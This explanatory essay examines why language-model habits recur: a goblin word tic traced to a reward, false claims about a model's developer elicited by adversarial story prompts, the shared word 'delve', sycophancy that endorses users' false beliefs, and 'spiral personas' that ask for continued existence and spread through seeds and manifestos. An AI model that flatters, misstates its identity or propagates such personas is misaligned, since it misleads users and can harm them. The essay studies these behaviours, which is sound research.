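That post also shows how easily an outside test can miss such a habit. It quotes Arena, a site where people compare models, which had plotted creature words across successive GPT models and confirmed the habit in its own traffic. But when the post's author asked models for a creature starting with "g" and a favorite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.5 never answered "goblin" in 20 attempts, while GPT-5.2 did so 13 times. The author concluded that human feedback was probably not the cause, shortly before OpenAI traced the habit to a reward. The author had asked for single words, but the habit appeared in metaphors in longer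 answers.

### After the goblins were removed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This drop could have happened without any change to the model's weights. If Nerdy accounted for two-thirds of the mentions and its users switched to other settings, the total would fall by about two-thirds.

GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, so the habit had persisted and grown rather than returned after being removed. It most likely carried over through the fine-tuning data, because OpenAI found the creatures there. The company does not say whether it also used the faulty reward to train GPT-5.5, or whether that model inherited weights from an earlier one, and either could have contributed.

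For GPT-5.5, OpenAI relied on an instruction in Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the wording, which bans mentioning goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction changed the model's behavior without changing its weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin mentions back.

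For later training, the company removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. Models trained after these changes could show whether the changes ended the habit. GPT-5.6 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on August 6, 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. No count of creature words in either family appears to be public.

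Indirect evidence suggests that the goblins are at least no longer conspicuous. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, warns that Astra may repeat phrases across sessions and suggests a prompt to discourage stock wording. The prompt lists "delve", "leverage", "Bottom Line:" and several other habits, but no creatures. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026), a review of evidence up to October 1, 2026, describes complaints about Astra's dense wording and repeated explanations, but none about goblins. However, the review includes only a few reports on Astra, and the guide may not list every habit. Arena could provide better evidence by extending its plot to the newer models, because Arena adds no instruction against mentioning creatures.

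Even a count of zero would not show which change had worked, because OpenAI removed the personality, the reward and the data. To test whether inherited data alone can sustain the habit, the company would have to train one model with the creature words in its data but without the reward, and another without either. It would also have to look for new pet words, because a filter for creature words can leave the playful style in place, and the model could start overusing some other metaphor.

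### Models that name the wrong developer

Some models identify themselves as another company's assistant. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models claimed the wrong developer at least once. Five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, and some made more than one false claim.

Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tried to make 16 models misidentify themselves. They wrote 12 prompts that hid questions about identity inside stories, hypothetical situations or pictures, and ran each one ten times. Models that couldn't process images received only the nine text prompts. If a model avoided the question, another model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. A third model then judged the conversation. MiniMax-M2.5 made direct, first-person false claims about its identity in 82% of conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74% and Step-3.5-Flash in 66%. GPT-5.4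 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did. The prompts were designed to provoke these mistakes, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer.

The mistakes also became much rarer between versions, falling from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in Kimi K2.6, and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that developers may have trained the newer models more firmly on their own identities. If so, the lower rates don't mean that the models inherited less from other companies, because a developer can teach a model its correct name without removing anything else it learned from the same data.

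Similar rewards are an unlikely explanation for this habit, because no developer wants its product to advertise a competitor. That leaves three main possibilities:

- The developer trained the model on another model's answers and failed to remove the name.
- The model learned the name from web pages containing chatbot answers, like those DeepSeek-AI found in its pretraining data.
- The developer started from another company's open weights, in which case the name came with them.

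The second possibility can cause at least occasional mistakes. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) asked four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about their identity. OpenAI's o4-mini once claimed to be Claude Instant, and its o3 was confused about its identity in three trials. In 314 other trials, the models named the correct family. This result doesn't suggest that OpenAI had distilled Claude, and web text containing Claude's answers would be enough to explain one slip. It is harder to say whether web text could explain a rate of 82%, because Krishna and Jain used prompts that were much more misleading and the models had different identity training.

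An unexpected model name can be correct if the service is running a different model from the one it claims to provide. *Forty Questions* (2026) checked 96 online services that each claimed to provide a particular model. It confirmed the claim for 92 and found that one of the other four was running a substitute. A tester should rule out substitution before treating an unexpected name as inherited.

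### Verbal habits shared by different companies' models

The same method can help distinguish inheritance from independent convergence. *Forty Questions* draws on a survey that asked 105 models 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a color", eight times each. The models agreed strongly on many answers, but this is weak evidence of copying because similar web text and fine-tuning could lead unrelated models to the same answers.

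Unusual answers are more informative. Models tended to repeat them when asked again, and 40 answers were enough to identify their source among 94 models with 92.5% accuracy. *Forty Questions* proposes using such answers to check whether one company's model derives from another's. An unusual answer that two models share suggests that one copied it from the other or that both copied it from the same source.

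Longer texts contain many more such clues. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed leading models stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 developers. They asked the leading models to name the developer behind each text, without a list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model tested was right for more than 35% of texts from the other eight developers. The tested models usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, and texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's.

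The 98% figure is evidence that models don't all drift toward a single style. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all train on web text and reward answers that people like, but their models write differently enough to tell apart.

Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain the confusion over the other developers. A judge that doesn't recognize a style might also guess a famous company, which would explain the low accuracy but not so easily why Kimi is mistaken for one company's model and Qwen for another's. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, so inheritance is a plausible explanation for Kimi's style. Still, Moonshot could have arrived at similar prose by rewarding the same qualities that Anthropic does. Unusual phrases shared by Kimi K3 and the Claude version available when Moonshot collected its data would be stronger evidence of inheritance than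 a general resemblance.

The word "delve" has a longer history. Wu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Juzek and Ward that identified 21 such words by comparing trends in scientific abstracts with the differences between abstracts written by humans and by GPT-3.5. Its model comparisons pointed to preference training as a plausible cause. Two years later, "delve" is on OpenAI's list of words to discourage in GPT-6. The list doesn't show how often Astra uses the word, but the word's inclusion suggests that the problem has lasted through several generations of models.

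Preference training could have renewed the habit in each generation, or models could have copied it from earlier ones. Models may now also learn it from web data. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate by Kobak and others that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, so a model trained only on scientific papers can still pick up some of an older model's vocabulary. For habits this old, shared web data and inheritance through outputs now partly overlap as explanations.

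### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them without good reason. In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too approving. The company's standard evaluations and measures of user preference had missed the problem, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Going back to the earlier model removed whatever the update had added to the weights, but not the sycophancy the earlier model already had.

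Similar behavior has appeared in models from many developers. Wu and colleagues summarize research in which Sharma and others studied early Claude, GPT and Llama models and found that people often preferred answers that matched their stated views. Training on those preferences could make the models less truthful. In a later study in *Science*, Cheng and others found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the same study, advice that validated users made them less willing to repair conflicts, but they preferred the assistants that gave it.

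These results make a shared reward the best explanation for why sycophancy recurs. Companies with different base models and data still depend on ratings from people who enjoy agreement, so each new round of preference training can teach the habit again. Inherited text may add to it, but the habit can recur without it. By contrast, one unusual reward at one company encouraged the goblins.

Sycophancy can also return when developers train for a trait that seems harmless, such as warmth. Ibrahim and others fine-tuned five models to sound warmer, and their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. The warmer models also endorsed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. A developer who removed sycophancy from one model could therefore bring it back in the next by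 making that model friendlier.

Sycophancy doesn't always increase from one release to the next. In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 for sycophancy and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Each average comes from about 4,000 test conversations, but the difference is small. Reports on ChatGPT conflict. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some users say its flattery is as bad as ever, while the writer's own five tests suggested otherwise. Unless the same test is run on successive releases, it is hard to tell whether a habit has returned or users have become better at noticing it.

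### Spiral personas

The clearest attempt to apply meme theory to deployed models concerns a group of chatbot characters that Adele Lopez calls *spiral personas*, because they often talked about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Lopez describes looking through hundreds or perhaps thousands of online accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners believed that they had "awakened" an AI. The characters were rare before 2025 and suddenly became common at the start of April that year. Lopez suspects an update to GPT-4o in late March, because the vast majority of the cases began with that model.

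Many users then helped their personas spread. They posted *seeds*, which were short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and *spores*, which were longer descriptions meant to recreate a particular persona, sometimes in another company's model. They also published manifestos, many explicitly meant to enter the training data of future models.

*Persona Parasitology* (2026) argues that the replicator is a meme, a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models, rather than the persona, which is more like a symptom of infection. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while the meme behind it spread in ways that harmed its users. Success also depends on reaching new conversations, so a short-lived persona may leave many descendants, while one whose text never leaves its original conversation has none, even if it lasts for months.

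The post also borrows an idea from parasitology, that how a parasite spreads affects how much harm it can do to its host. A meme that depends on a long relationship with one user needs that user to keep functioning. A meme that spreads through training data needs the user only until the text is online, so it could do more harm and still spread. The post predicts that different strains should emerge for different routes, and that features which help a persona spread, such as asking for continued existence or encouraging users to post seeds, should last longer than decorative symbols. According to the post, if the personas still all looked alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. No one appears to have done a systematic survey to check.

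One commenter on the post offers a simpler explanation. Language models learned vaguely spiritual writing from their training data, some users respond to it very enthusiastically, and training for approval or engagement strengthened it. The commenter adds that new cases largely stopped appearing after GPT-4o was gone. If that is right, the personas depended heavily on one model, and the seeds and manifestos did little to establish them in others.

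Lopez's observations partly support this objection. Most large models could continue a spiral persona once a user introduced it, but GPT-4o was almost the only one that produced such personas unprompted. About half of the seeds Lopez tried still worked to some extent on ChatGPT 5. Text could therefore carry a persona to another model, but a person usually had to keep supplying the text.

Lopez also found poor fidelity in one supposed form of communication between personas. Several models were asked to translate a message made up of emoji and other symbols. Their translations shared loose themes, such as freedom of thought and the need for community, but differed in most details. Kimi K2's version was about protecting human imagination while machines help people think. If the receiving model reconstructs most of the meaning from its own associations, little of the original meaning is passed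 on for selection to act on.

Another commenter objects that models don't evolve by natural selection, because training shapes their weights and computers copy those weights without errors. This is a good argument against treating the model as the evolving organism, but a weaker one against the post's theory, which is about text. Users and chatbots rewrite seeds, and some versions could spread more widely than others. This amounts to selection only if the changes that help a seed spread survive the next rewriting.

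Sperber's distinction between a model and a trigger suggests that spores and seeds may work differently. A spore that specifies a persona's name, history and favorite symbols gives the next chatbot many details to copy. A short seed may only trigger a kind of character that the chatbot can already produce, much as one person's laugh sets off another's. Researchers could test this by replacing the spirals in a seed with ladders and passing the resulting text through several fresh conversations. If the ladders lasted, the personas would be copying them, but if spirals came back, the model's own tendencies would be the likelier source. The "spiritual bliss" conversations between copies of Claude, which Lopez considers part of the same phenomenon, give some reason to expect spirals. They began without a seed, and one of them filled up with spiral emoji.

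None of this yet shows that models inherit these habits through retraining. Another commenter points out that Lopez's cases developed within conversations, apparently before any spiral manifestos existed for a model to train on. The manifestos could influence only later models. Showing that they did would require training two models identically, except with the manifestos removed from one model's data, and counting how often each produced a spiral persona without being asked.
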